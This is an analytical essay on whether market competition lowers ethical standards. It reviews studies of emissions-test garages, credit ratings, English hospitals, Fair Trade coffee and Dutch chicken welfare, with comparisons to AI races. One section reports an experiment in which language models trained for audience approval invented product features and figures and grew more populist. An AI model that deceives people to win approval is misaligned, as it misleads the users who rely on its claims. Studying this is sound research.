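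The payoffs help explain why so much unsafe play persisted. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 61 points when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 when it is 60 per cent and 7 when it is 90 per cent. Players in the low-risk group therefore faced no dilemma, since both could expect slightly more by always choosing Unsafe. In the other two groups, they did much better if both stayed safe. But against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe round was enough to win the whole prize. Even in the riskiest group, that round carried only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and raised a player's expected earnings from 59 points to 99. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, a small lead was very valuable. This explains why players took some risk, but not why they chose Unsafe in more than half of all rounds.

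After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe roughly doubled when their rival had just done so. If people do copy each other, caution could spread too, much as one firm's restraint slows its rival in the models of the AGI race. But some of the pattern may arise because some pairs were more reckless from the start. In an analysis that allowed for this, the estimated effect of the rival's last move fell by more than half and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

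The finding in the paper's title is shakier. Players who were behind did choose Unsafe more often in some versions of the analysis, but the result was barely statistically significant in one version and not significant in another. In the simplest version, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The rules also encouraged recklessness in players who were behind, because Unsafe earned extra points and only winners could suffer a setback. Unlike those players, a real company that is behind can still cause an accident.

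The experiment can't measure how much competition reduces safety, because every player had a rival. Setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas concerns about AI are largely about harm to other people. The comparison between risk levels is also uncertain, because the researchers added the 10 per cent risk group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent risk group.

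### Language models that learn to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University experimented on language models instead of people. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

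For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winners. In a second training method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards, the trained model competed against the untrained version on new items, and a stronger model checked the messages for deception. In sales, it looked for claims that might break consumer protection law. In the other two arenas, it checked for disinformation by looking for figures that did not appear in the source.

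The table gives the results for the second training method. A model that had learned nothing would win 50 per cent of its contests.

| Arena and model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
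| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six comparisons. One pitch for a watch case advertised "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description did not mention silicone. A post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, when the article had said at least 78. Campaign statements also became more populist. The share with phrases like "take back" rose from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama.

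The paper's summary makes the effect look larger. For example, it reports 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. It also pairs the gain from one model or training method with the rise in deception from another. The 14 per cent increase in deception in Llama's sales pitches is about three or four more pitches out of 1,024, which could be chance. Qwen's social media result is much less likely to be chance, since the number of posts with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49. Llama became more popular on social media while inventing fewer figures, so winning doesn't always require deception.

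The results also depend on who is judging. The simulated people in the main experiment had short biographies, including some of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading sales claims and populist language increased again, by 18 and 19 per cent on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal behaviour became slightly less common.

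When El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, the volunteers preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56 per cent of the time, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. But neither the volunteers nor the simulated shoppers received the products, so they couldn't discover that the case was not silicone, send it back, or avoid the seller next time. The experiment therefore leaves out the loss of future sales that keeps firms honest in Klein and Leffler's model. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications and so reduce the problem.

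It is also unclear how much the experiment shows about competition. The two messages that competed during training came from the same model, and a monopolist that wanted to sell more would train its model in the same way. El and Zou tested the effect of rewarding a model for approval from people who can't check its claims. Either competition or ordinary greed may give companies a stronger reason to do this.

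### From volunteers to firms

These experiments are most useful for judging whether competition changes people's scruples, and it seems to change them only slightly. In the egg farm example, the thresholds were scruples worth $4,000 and $6,000 a month. Suppose that farmers' scruples have a standard deviation of about $1,000 a month. An effect of 0.086 standard deviations would then lower each farmer's scruples by $86 a month. A few farmers near a threshold would change their minds, but for the rest, what they earn with and without cages would matter far more. This mildly supports models like Dewatripont and Tirole's, which assume that an owner's scruples stay the same as rivals arrive. Shleifer's prediction that owners become less ethical as they grow poorer remains untested, because none of the volunteers had a livelihood at stake.

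Experiments with simulated buyers are less informative about shoppers in general but perhaps more informative about AI companies, which can train models on users' approval in much the way that El and Zou did. El and Zou also point out that people may soon let AI assistants shop for them, and a simulated customer would then be close to the real one. For now, it is risky to assume that language models behave as people do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which put leading models into idealised AI races, describes their strategies as extreme and people's as more varied.

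The experiments also leave out the main mechanism of the race argument, which is that careless firms in a market can grow while careful ones shrink or close. In the experiments, everyone stays to the end and counts equally in the average. Suppose ten firms of equal size share a market and one of them cuts corners. If its sales double every year while the other nine firms' sales stay flat, after five years it makes 78 per cent of all sales, although none of the owners has changed how she behaves. An experimenter who measured the owners' average conduct would conclude that competition had no effect.

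## Data from ordinary industries

In a real market, unlike in these experiments, a careless firm can take customers from a careful one. Vehicle emissions testing in New York State is a good place to look for this because the state records every test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 garages, petrol stations and other licensed businesses. The state relied on these businesses to fail cars with faulty emissions controls, but the drivers who paid for the tests wanted to pass.

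### What a failed test costs a garage

The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage could not attract drivers by charging less. It could earn far more from repairs. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost its owner more than $2,200 a year in service and repairs, and garages typically kept about half of that kind of revenue as gross profit. A loyal customer with such a car could be worth $1,100 a year to the garage, forty times the higher test fee.

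Drivers whose cars failed the test were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and garages with more rivals nearby were more likely to lose the drivers they failed. A failed test could bring in repair work, but the driver was free to take the car elsewhere. Drivers who spent $450 on repairs could get a one-year exemption if the car still failed.

A mechanic who wanted to pass a faulty car could test a healthy car of the same model in its place. He could also erase the fault codes in the faulty car's computer. Erasing them resets the indicators that show whether the computer is ready for a test, and the car then needs a good deal of driving before they show that it is ready again. The rules let a car pass with one or two indicators not ready, which gave mechanics some room to cheat.

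Bennett and colleagues measured competition by counting the other test stations within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each station. Nearly half of the stations had none. The researchers then compared pass rates for cars of the same make and model, allowing for age, mileage, year and neighbourhood.

The pass rate rose by 0.089 percentage points with each extra rival. Since 93 per cent of cars passed on average, roughly one in eighty of the cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to the fifth or sixth rival.

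### Were the garages cheating?

The 442 stations that tested only their own fleets, such as those of the police or Verizon, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbouring stations. If cars passed more often in areas with more stations for innocent reasons, such as better mechanics, pass rates should have risen at these stations too.

The effect of competition also depended on the car's age. Cheating was easier with cars from model years 1996 to 2000, which could pass with two indicators not ready, than with newer cars, which could have only one. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones. Extra rivals also made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less inclined to switch garages.

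It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all of this, but Bennett and colleagues accept that they cannot prove competition caused the leniency. Garages choose where to open, and an owner willing to cheat may prefer a street where drivers can easily shop around.

New garages responded to rivals most strongly. They could not offer an introductory price, and 40 per cent of them closed within a year. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.29 percentage points at a garage in its first year, compared with 0.07 at an established one. With no rivals nearby, a new garage's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established garage's. By these estimates, new garages were more lenient than established ones only where they had more than four rivals within two blocks. These figures suggest a narrower conclusion than that of Bennett and colleagues, who conclude that entrants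 lead the "race to the bottom".

Competition also seems to have reduced the share of very strict garages. Among garages that never had a neighbour, 10.9 per cent were in the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1 per cent of those that had at least one. Strict garages may have relaxed their standards or closed, and the race argument predicts both.

### How much pollution competition added

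Bennett and colleagues estimate that if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles, at least 39,000 more tests would have failed over the four years, adding about 2 per cent to the nearly two million failures on record. Earlier studies of older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder, 2012) found that when a state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away, too quickly for genuine repairs to explain.

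So most of the cheating probably did not depend on having a rival within two blocks. But a garage with no rival that close still faces competition, because drivers will travel further for an easy pass. The study measures the effect of one more nearby rival, which may be much smaller than the effect of having any competition.

The estimate of the harm is less certain. Bennett and colleagues estimated that the extra pollution equalled that of a million additional cars, assuming each wrongly passed car polluted about twenty times as much as an average one. Only the worst 1 per cent of cars are that dirty, whereas 7 per cent fail the test. The 39,000 passes were also spread over four years, so even on that assumption the extra pollution at any one time would be closer to that of 200,000 cars.

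Whatever the exact figure, the drivers got what they wanted and their neighbours breathed the resulting pollution. The market served its customers very well, so supporters of the customer argument can't object that it failed them.

Jason Snyder, a co-author, had already found a purer example of a competitive race among liver-transplant centres. Centres that faced competition put patients into intensive care unnecessarily, to make them appear sicker and move them up the waiting list. Since rival centres did the same, the livers went to much the same patients as if every centre had been honest.

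### Did the fixed price cause the problem?

The garages behaved as Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts when firms cannot change their prices and customers want a lower standard. This is only a partial test of the model because every garage in the study charged a fixed fee. A fuller test would also include garages that set their own fees.

The model also implies that a higher fixed price makes matters worse. Bennett and colleagues compared garages on either side of the border between the $27 and $11 zones, and found no clear difference in how they responded to rivals. This is weak evidence against the model, because the $16 difference is small compared with the repair business that a garage hoped to win. Garages could also set their own repair prices, so in principle an honest garage could have failed a car and offered a discount on the work, but few discounts would save the customer as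 much as avoiding the repair.

Garages that were lenient with older cars gave newer cars little or no extra leniency, despite having the same rivals and charging the same fee, because the newer cars' test was harder to fake. This suggests that making tests harder to fake can reduce leniency without limiting competition. Inspectors can also help, but New York conducted about 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked or suspended only 175 licences as a result, about one for every 65 stations.

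### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. The company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating, and it wants a high one so that it can borrow at a lower interest rate. Investors use the ratings without paying for them and want them to be accurate. As with emissions tests, the paying customer prefers leniency, while others bear most of the harm.

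Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the credit rating business. Then a third agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers. In a typical industry it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew much more in some industries than in others. In real estate its average share rose from 17 per cent in the late 1990s to 42 per cent in the early 2000s, but in air, sea and road transport it rose only from 12 to 15 per cent. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences to measure the effect of competition on the two older agencies.

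The older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step better, such as A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same firms over time and accounted for their finances, the figure fell to about one in nine and was only marginally significant. Firms with heavy debts, which had the most to gain from a good rating, benefited most.

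Ratings also became less informative, which suggests that the higher ratings were not simply more accurate. Bond prices tracked ratings less closely. Firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safe where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high. These default figures come from one version of the analysis and rest on fewer than 200 defaults.

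Becker and Milbourn found little sign that Fitch grew fastest where ratings were rising anyway or where defaults were hard to predict. Fitch's share did not follow an industry's borrowing or profits, and accounting figures predicted default just as well where its share was high. The bonds that Fitch chose to rate also tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies, which would make any upward effect on ratings look smaller.

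Becker and Milbourn favour an explanation like Klein and Leffler's, in which Fitch's arrival reduced the future profits that gave the older agencies a reason to stay honest. Many bonds run for ten or twenty years, so it can take a long time to judge a rating, which makes the problem worse. If buyers take ten years to discover cheating instead of one, the threshold in Klein and Leffler's formula falls from 21 times the honest profit to about 2.6 times.

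Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. They also measured competition by Fitch's share, but found no relation between that share and ratings after adjusting for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also allowed for lasting differences between industries, so the result seems to depend on how researchers make the adjustment. The disagreement casts more doubt on the claim that ratings rose than on the claim that they became worse at predicting default.

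*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that the effect of competition depended on the competitor. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

Stock analysts, like credit rating agencies, sell opinions about companies, but the investors who use analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly, while rating agencies are paid by the companies they rate. Analysts' forecasts also prove right or wrong much sooner than ratings do. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2010 study by Hong and Kacperczyk in which competition improved analysts' work. If the source of payment explains why competition affected analysts and rating agencies differently, changing who pays could do more good than reducing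 the number of agencies.

### English hospitals under two sets of price rules

Hospitals differ from garages and rating agencies because their poor work harms the patient. The English National Health Service (NHS) also tried competition twice under different rules, which gives a rare chance to see how much the rules matter.

In the NHS of the 1990s, public agencies and some family doctors bought care on patients' behalf and negotiated with hospitals over price. These buyers could see prices and waiting times, but the government did not publish hospitals' death rates until 1999. In *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, Propper, Burgess and Green (2004) compared deaths among heart-attack patients at about 200 hospital trusts, the public bodies that run NHS hospitals. They measured competition by how many trusts lay within half an hour's drive, relative to the local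 population.

Propper and colleagues found that high competition between hospital trusts (the 75th percentile), compared with fairly low competition (the 25th), was associated with a death rate about 0.9 percentage points higher among heart-attack patients. The average death rate was 19 per cent. They call the effect small, though at a trust with 300 heart-attack patients a year it would mean two or three more deaths annually.

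Areas with many hospitals are often poor inner cities, where patients arrive in worse health. The researchers allowed for patients' age and sex and for local unemployment, but data from a single period can't rule out that poorer health explains the worse results. A second study, *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003), therefore followed hospitals from 1991 to 1999, as the government introduced competition, promoted it and then discouraged it. It again found worse results for heart-attack patients where competition was stronger, but also shorter waiting times. Hospitals seem to have cut waiting times, which buyers could see, at the expense of quality of care, which was hidden from them.

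In 2006 the government brought competition back in a different form. It set a fixed price for each treatment, so hospitals could no longer win business by charging less. Patients needing planned treatment could choose from at least five hospitals, and the government began publishing more information about quality.

In *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues examined the records of 433,325 heart-attack patients from 2002 to 2008. Death rates fell everywhere over that period, from 15.6 to 12.0 per cent. Before the reform, they fell at about the same pace in areas with many hospitals as in areas with few. Afterwards, they fell faster where patients had more choice. The death rate fell by about 0.39 percentage points a year more in an area with four hospitals of equal size than in an area with two, which is roughly four lives for every thousand patients.

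Cooper and colleagues judged competition by heart attacks partly because people having one do not shop around, so a hospital could not improve its figures by attracting healthier patients. They expected hospitals competing for planned operations to become better managed in general, which would help emergency patients too. This is plausible, but it adds a step to the argument. When they looked at each year separately, only the change in 2007 was clearly distinguishable from chance.

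Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010) reached a similar conclusion in *Death by Market Power*, using a broader set of results from 162 hospitals. After the reform, patients in areas with more competition were less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more. Before the reform, death rates had been higher in those areas. So the price rules mattered, but it is unclear how far they made competition helpful and how far they only ended the harm that the old kind was doing.

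The fixed price also has to exceed the cost of treating another patient, or hospitals have no reason to attract one. Gowrisankaran and Town studied heart-attack and pneumonia patients in the Los Angeles area and found more deaths where hospitals faced more competition, even though Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, set the price. They suggested that Medicare was paying too little.

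A fixed price therefore does not lead to misconduct by itself. New York's garages and England's hospitals after 2006 both had fixed prices, and competition pushed them towards what their customers wanted, which was a passing test result at the garages and survival at the hospitals. Few patients can judge a hospital themselves, but in England their family doctors see the results of many operations and advise the next patient. Klein and Leffler's argument applies only when buyers return and remember, as these doctors do.

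### Carmakers and corporate misconduct

The car industry is a harder test of the customer argument than hospitals, because people who buy cleaner cars are paying to protect others. *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (Philippe Aghion, Roland Bénabou and colleagues, 2023) combined patents from more than 8,000 firms in the industry with surveys of people's willingness to pay for a cleaner environment in the countries where those firms sold. Firms whose customers cared more about the environment patented more clean technology, and the effect was stronger where competition was stronger.

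The clean firm example, in which buyers pay 12 more for a unit that costs 10 more to make, helps explain why. A monopolist that switches to clean production gains up to 2 on each unit it already sells. A firm with rivals can gain the same 2, or use part of it to offer buyers a better deal and take customers from firms that have not switched. Competition therefore increases the reward for doing what customers value, if they value it at more than it costs to provide.

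The same reasoning gives no grounds to expect cleaner cars where buyers don't care how much cars pollute. Patents also measure invention, not pollution. If competition makes cars cheaper as well as cleaner, people may buy more of them, and total emissions could still rise.

*Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Jie Chen, Xuan Tian and two colleagues, summarises their study of misconduct more generally. They measured how much rivals' changing products threatened each company, and found that companies under greater threat committed less misconduct. To get better evidence of cause and effect, they looked at large tariff cuts, which suddenly expose an industry to foreign competition, and found that misconduct fell in those industries too.

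Their other results suggest why. Competition made the most difference where managers had more reason to neglect their duties, and less where oversight was already good. Companies under pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Companies that misbehaved later lost ground in their markets, but only if they faced real competition, as the customer argument predicts.

This seems to contradict the evidence from garages, but the two studies may concern different kinds of misconduct. A manager who ignores a faulty machine until it injures someone saves himself trouble but costs the company money, which is harder to afford under competition. A garage that passes a polluting car pleases its customer and makes money. Competition could easily reduce the first kind of misconduct and increase the second. Tax avoidance is also profitable, and Bennett and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Cai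 and Liu that linked it with competition among Chinese manufacturers.

The evidence from tariff cuts is also less conclusive than it looks. A company facing cheap imports may close its most dangerous factory or move the work abroad, which would improve its record without improving its conduct. Researchers can also count only the misconduct that somebody discovered.

### The cases compared

The table answers the four questions from the opening section for each of the five clearest cases. It leaves out the study of corporate misconduct, which covers too many industries to have a single answer to any of the questions.

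| Case | Who bears the harm of a low standard? | Can customers see the quality? | Can firms charge more for a higher standard? | Is there a first-mover prize? | What happened with more competition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | People who breathe the air | Yes, they see at once whether the car passed | No, the state fixes the fee | No | Slightly more leniency |
| Bond ratings | Mostly investors, who do not pay for the rating | Borrowers see the rating at once, but investors may wait years to judge it | Hardly, since borrowers prefer a generous rating | No | Higher and less accurate ratings, though researchers dispute the rise |
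| English hospitals in the 1990s | Patients | Buyers saw prices and waiting times but not death rates | With difficulty, since buyers had tight budgets | No | More heart-attack deaths, shorter waits |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients | Partly, through family doctors and published figures | No, but a good hospital attracts more patients at the fixed price | No | Fewer heart-attack deaths |
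| Clean car technology | Mostly people other than the buyer | Largely, since buyers know what kind of engine they are getting | Yes, where buyers care | Some, because a patent keeps rivals out | More clean patents where buyers care |

What the customer wants and can see fits the results better than the column on who bears the harm, which does not predict them by itself. Patients bore the harm in both periods, yet competition seems to have increased deaths in the first and reduced them in the second. Outsiders bear most of the harm from dirty cars, yet competition encouraged cleaner technology where buyers were willing to pay for it. In the two worst cases for the customer argument, the garages and the rating agencies, customers could see the standard and wanted it to be lower.

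Five cases can't establish a rule, and researchers may have picked these industries because they expected to find something. The studies also measure different things. A pass rate is only indirect evidence of fraud, and a death rate depends on how ill the patients were as well as how well the hospital treated them. In most of the studies, competition means somewhat more rivals in a market that already had a few, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a monopoly gains its first rival.

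None of the five industries offers a large reward for being first. A garage that loses a customer this year can win another next year, and no hospital gains a permanent lead by finishing an operation first. They therefore provide good evidence about competition for customers but almost none about races in which one winner takes most of the reward.

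## What buyers pay for ethical goods

Carmakers patented more clean technology in countries where people said they would pay more for a cleaner environment. But people can say so in a survey without spending anything, and the argument that customers will reward ethical firms depends on people actually paying more. The best test is to change labels and prices in real shops, where people spend their own money and don't know anyone is studying them.

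### Fair Trade coffee in 26 shops

In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) studied demand for Fair Trade goods in 26 New England shops of an American grocery chain. Fair Trade is a certification scheme that forbids child labour and guarantees farmers a minimum price. At the time, it also paid coffee growers 20 cents a pound above the market price.

The researchers chose two certified coffees that the shops sold loose from bins, a French Roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99. In random order, each shop put a Fair Trade label on the bins for four weeks and a label with only the brand name for another four. Both labels were the same size and colour, because a bright new label might raise sales regardless of what was printed on it.

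Sales of the two coffees were about 10 per cent higher when they carried the Fair Trade label. Sales of the blend rose by about 13 per cent and those of the French Roast by about 8 per cent, though the second figure is less certain. Some of the increase replaced sales of other coffees, as sales of a similar dark roast without the label fell by about 9 per cent.

In a second experiment, the shops raised the price of both coffees by $1 and put up a sign linking the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the French Roast, the more expensive coffee, stayed about the same, but sales of the blend fell by 30 per cent. In the chain's earlier sales data, when no sign mentioned Fair Trade, sales of either coffee shifted by roughly 30 per cent after a price change of this size. So French Roast buyers seem to have accepted the increase because of its purpose, while buyers of the blend reacted much as they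 would have to any other increase.

The French Roast data are consistent with anything from a 13 per cent fall in sales to an 18 per cent rise, but even a 13 per cent fall would be much smaller than usual. The researchers had no data on individual customers, so they can't say whether the same people kept buying.

These shoppers were not typical. The chain charged more than most and promoted organic farming. Of the customers surveyed there, 90 per cent knew what the Fair Trade label meant, whereas a 2007 survey found that only 23 per cent of American consumers recognised it. But the experiments took place in 2008 and 2009, during a deep recession, when people were probably watching prices more closely than usual.

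The extra $1 was five times the premium that growers received. Most large American coffee retailers absorbed the cost and charged the same for Fair Trade coffee as for similar coffee without the label. This can make sense even for a company that cares only about profit. Suppose certification adds 20 cents a pound to costs and raises sales from 100 pounds to 110. The company then spends $22 to sell 10 more pounds, so it gains if it was already making a profit of more than $2.20 a pound. But a 20-cent premium is less than 2 per cent of the shelf price, and many safety and ethical standards cost far more than that.

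### Laboratory markets in Switzerland and China

The shoppers in New England could choose only among the coffees on sale. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) also let sellers respond. Firms in their laboratory market could either make a product cheaply and cost a bystander money, or spend more and avoid the harm. Consumers then decided which product to buy and at what price.

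In the Swiss experiment, many firms and consumers kept choosing the harmless product, and it sold for more than the harmful one. This remained broadly true when there were more competing sellers or consumers had less information. The experiment is a better test of the customer argument than the mouse and leprosy experiments, which didn't offer participants a harmless product to buy. It is also some evidence against a simple version of the race argument, under which more sellers would have driven out the harmless product.

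The harmful product was significantly more common when the researchers ran the market in China. Yet the Chinese participants showed as much concern for other people as the Swiss did outside a market, so the difference doesn't seem to come from how kind people were in general. Perhaps people in the two countries had different ideas of what a buyer owes to strangers. If so, a company that sells worldwide can't assume that all its customers will reward the same standards. In both countries, consumers in the market showed less concern for bystanders than people who made a similar choice alone.

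Bartling, Valero and Weber varied consumers' incomes in a laboratory market and found that consumers bought a larger share of responsible products when their incomes rose. This supports the part of Shleifer's argument about richer shoppers, although a bonus in an experiment is not much like a lifetime of higher wages. Public discussion may also promote responsible behaviour in markets. It did so in a 2024 study by Bartling, Weber and two colleagues, according to the science news service idw. The study did not examine differences in nationality or income among the participants, and such differences could make it harder for them to agree.

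### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In 2013 Dutch poultry farmers, meat processors and supermarkets agreed to replace ordinary supermarket chicken by 2020 with the "Chicken of Tomorrow", which would grow more slowly, have slightly more space and come from farms that polluted less. A supermarket that made the change alone risked losing its price-conscious customers, but if all the supermarkets made it together, those customers would have almost nowhere else to buy chicken.

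Competition law, which also limits what AI companies can promise one another, generally forbids rivals to agree to withdraw a product. These supermarkets sold about 95 per cent of the chicken that Dutch consumers bought. The law allows an exception if, among other things, consumers gain more from an agreement than they lose. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) therefore tried to measure what the new chicken was worth to consumers.

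It surveyed about 1,600 people using a method that *Valuing Sustainability?* (van der Veer, 2015) explains with a simplified example. A shopper chooses between two chickens. One lived 40 days, with 21 birds to a square metre, and costs €8 a kilogram. The other lived 45 days, with 19 birds to a square metre, and costs €10 a kilogram. If she picks the second, the longer life and extra space together are worth at least €2 a kilogram to her. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much people would pay for each feature.

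ACM found that consumers would pay 82 cents more per kilogram of chicken breast, 68 cents for the welfare improvements and 14 cents for the environmental ones. It estimated that the improvements would cost €1.46 per kilogram, so consumers would have lost 64 cents on each one. ACM objected to the agreement in January 2015, and the companies shelved it.

The survey also covered chicken with one star from the Better Life label, which the Dutch Society for the Protection of Animals runs. The table compares the three kinds of chicken, using the standards given in *Animal welfare, consumer welfare, and competition law* (Bos, van den Belt and Feindt, 2018).

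| | Ordinary chicken | Chicken of Tomorrow | One-star Better Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds per square metre | 21 | 19 | 12 |
| Growth per day | 66 g | 50 g | 42 g |
| Age at slaughter | 37–42 days | 49 days | 56 days |
| Covered outdoor area | No | No | Yes |
| Extra that people said they would pay per kilogram for welfare | – | €0.68 | €11.99 |

The last figure is hard to believe, because it is more than the full price supermarkets were charging for one-star chicken, which few people bought. ACM concluded that shops had failed to explain the chicken's advantages. A simpler explanation is that people answering a survey don't actually have to pay €11.99. If they exaggerated that premium, they may well have exaggerated the 82 cents too, which would strengthen ACM's case. But the survey may also have misjudged how much people value one improvement relative to another, since a chicken going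 outside is much easier to picture than the difference between 19 and 21 birds per square metre.

The loss to Dutch shoppers is also less certain than ACM's figures suggest, because ACM assumed that shoppers would bear the whole €1.46. If companies had passed on less than about 56 per cent of it, shoppers would have gained overall. Lusk, Thompson and Weimer (2019), in *The Cost and Market Impacts of Slow-Growth Broilers*, estimated that switching the entire American industry to slower-growing breeds would cost consumers $450 million a year and producers $3.1 billion. The Dutch market may work differently, and companies would still have to bear any cost they did not pass on.

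### What supermarkets did without the agreement

ACM had also rejected the claim that no supermarket could afford to raise welfare standards before its competitors did. It reasoned that supermarkets could compete on welfare because they already sold organic and Better Life chicken. Van der Veer found this unconvincing, because those were niche products for people who cared less about price. Most of the chicken sold was the cheapest kind, and a supermarket that stopped selling it could still lose many customers.

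By July 2017, however, every Dutch supermarket chain had its own brand of chicken similar to the Chicken of Tomorrow. At Albert Heijn, according to Bos and colleagues, this brand made up 76 per cent of chicken sales, one-star chicken 20 per cent and organic 3 per cent. In 2020, ACM reported in *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* that virtually all chicken sold in Dutch supermarkets met higher welfare standards than the agreement had planned. The market share of chicken with an independent welfare label had almost doubled between 2014 and 2018. ACM called the old plan "a bad deal for chickens and consumers" and concluded that competition can promote sustainability.

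This is probably the best single case for the customer argument, but it fits badly with ACM's figures. If the change was worth 82 cents to shoppers and cost €1.46, a supermarket that made it alone should have lost business. Either the cost was lower than ACM expected, shoppers valued the change more than they said, or the supermarkets made it for some reason other than what shoppers would pay.

Some evidence supports the last of these. The campaign group Wakker Dier had been publicly shaming supermarkets that sold cheap chicken from fast-growing birds, and the chains that switched escaped its criticism. Protesters have more influence over a company with a well-known name, as Shleifer said of Nike. The failed agreement may also have helped, because it gave the chains a common standard and let each know that its rivals were thinking of switching. Bos and colleagues think this shared idea of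 a better chicken made the change easier even without a formal deal.

So we can't tell how much competition achieved by itself. Albert Heijn's 76 per cent is also poor evidence of what its customers wanted, because shoppers can't choose ordinary chicken if it isn't on the shelf. The change also may not have reached most Dutch chickens. The original agreement excluded exports, which made up about 70 per cent of the country's production, and ACM's review covered only supermarkets.

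### Shoppers and citizens

Some critics objected mainly to measuring values by what shoppers will pay, and less to ACM's figures. ECDPM's *The sustainability dilemma in competition law* describes the approach as reducing sustainability to monetary standards. Bos and colleagues draw on the American philosopher Mark Sagoff, who argued that using cost-benefit economics to settle public questions such as environmental protection confuses two kinds of value. A person who supports a ban on cruel farming is making a claim about how we ought to treat animals, which others can dispute, whereas the amount she would add to her grocery bill is a fact about her budget and tastes. On this view, she is not necessarily a hypocrite if she votes for the ban and buys cheap chicken until it passes.

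Another objection is that the calculation leaves people out. The European Commission held that the benefits must go to those who buy the product, and that benefits to society as a whole do not count. Vegetarians may care about chickens more than anyone, but they buy none, so their views add nothing to the 82 cents. The chickens' own suffering counts only as far as shoppers think about it. Footprint's *Poultry pain can be reduced for a few pence* reports an estimate that slower-growing breeds spare chickens between 15 and 100 hours of intense pain, at a cost of about $1 per kilogram of meat. Whether that is worth $1 is a moral question, and we can't answer it by looking at what people buy.

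ACM reasonably replied that improving the lives of chickens is a job for policymakers, who can pass a law. Companies that agree to remove the cheapest product from the shelves are also setting policy, but nobody elected them, and they may profit from the higher price. Poor families would feel the increase most. But legislators may act slowly, or be unable to regulate imports. Van der Veer worried that competition authorities could then end up forcing companies to compete at the expense of animals, the environment or human rights.

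What shoppers pay limits what a company can charge for a higher standard, so purchases are the right measure for predicting what an unregulated market will supply. Even for people who reject Sagoff's argument, purchases are a much worse measure of which laws the same shoppers would support.

### Why people pay less than they say

In a 2006 survey that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, more than three-quarters of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more a pound for Fair Trade coffee. A few years later, Fair Trade had a little over 3 per cent of the retail coffee market. Similarly, shoppers say they care deeply about sweatshops, but the market for clothes made under fair conditions is small (Hainmueller and Hiscox 2015, *The Socially Conscious Consumer?*).

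Compassion in Food Business, which promotes animal welfare to food companies, cites a Dutch study in which 87.5 per cent of people said they would pay more than the actual extra cost of better welfare for chickens. Zomer, Benning and colleagues, some of whom worked at ACM, found that Dutch consumers' concern for animals showed only to a limited extent in what they bought.

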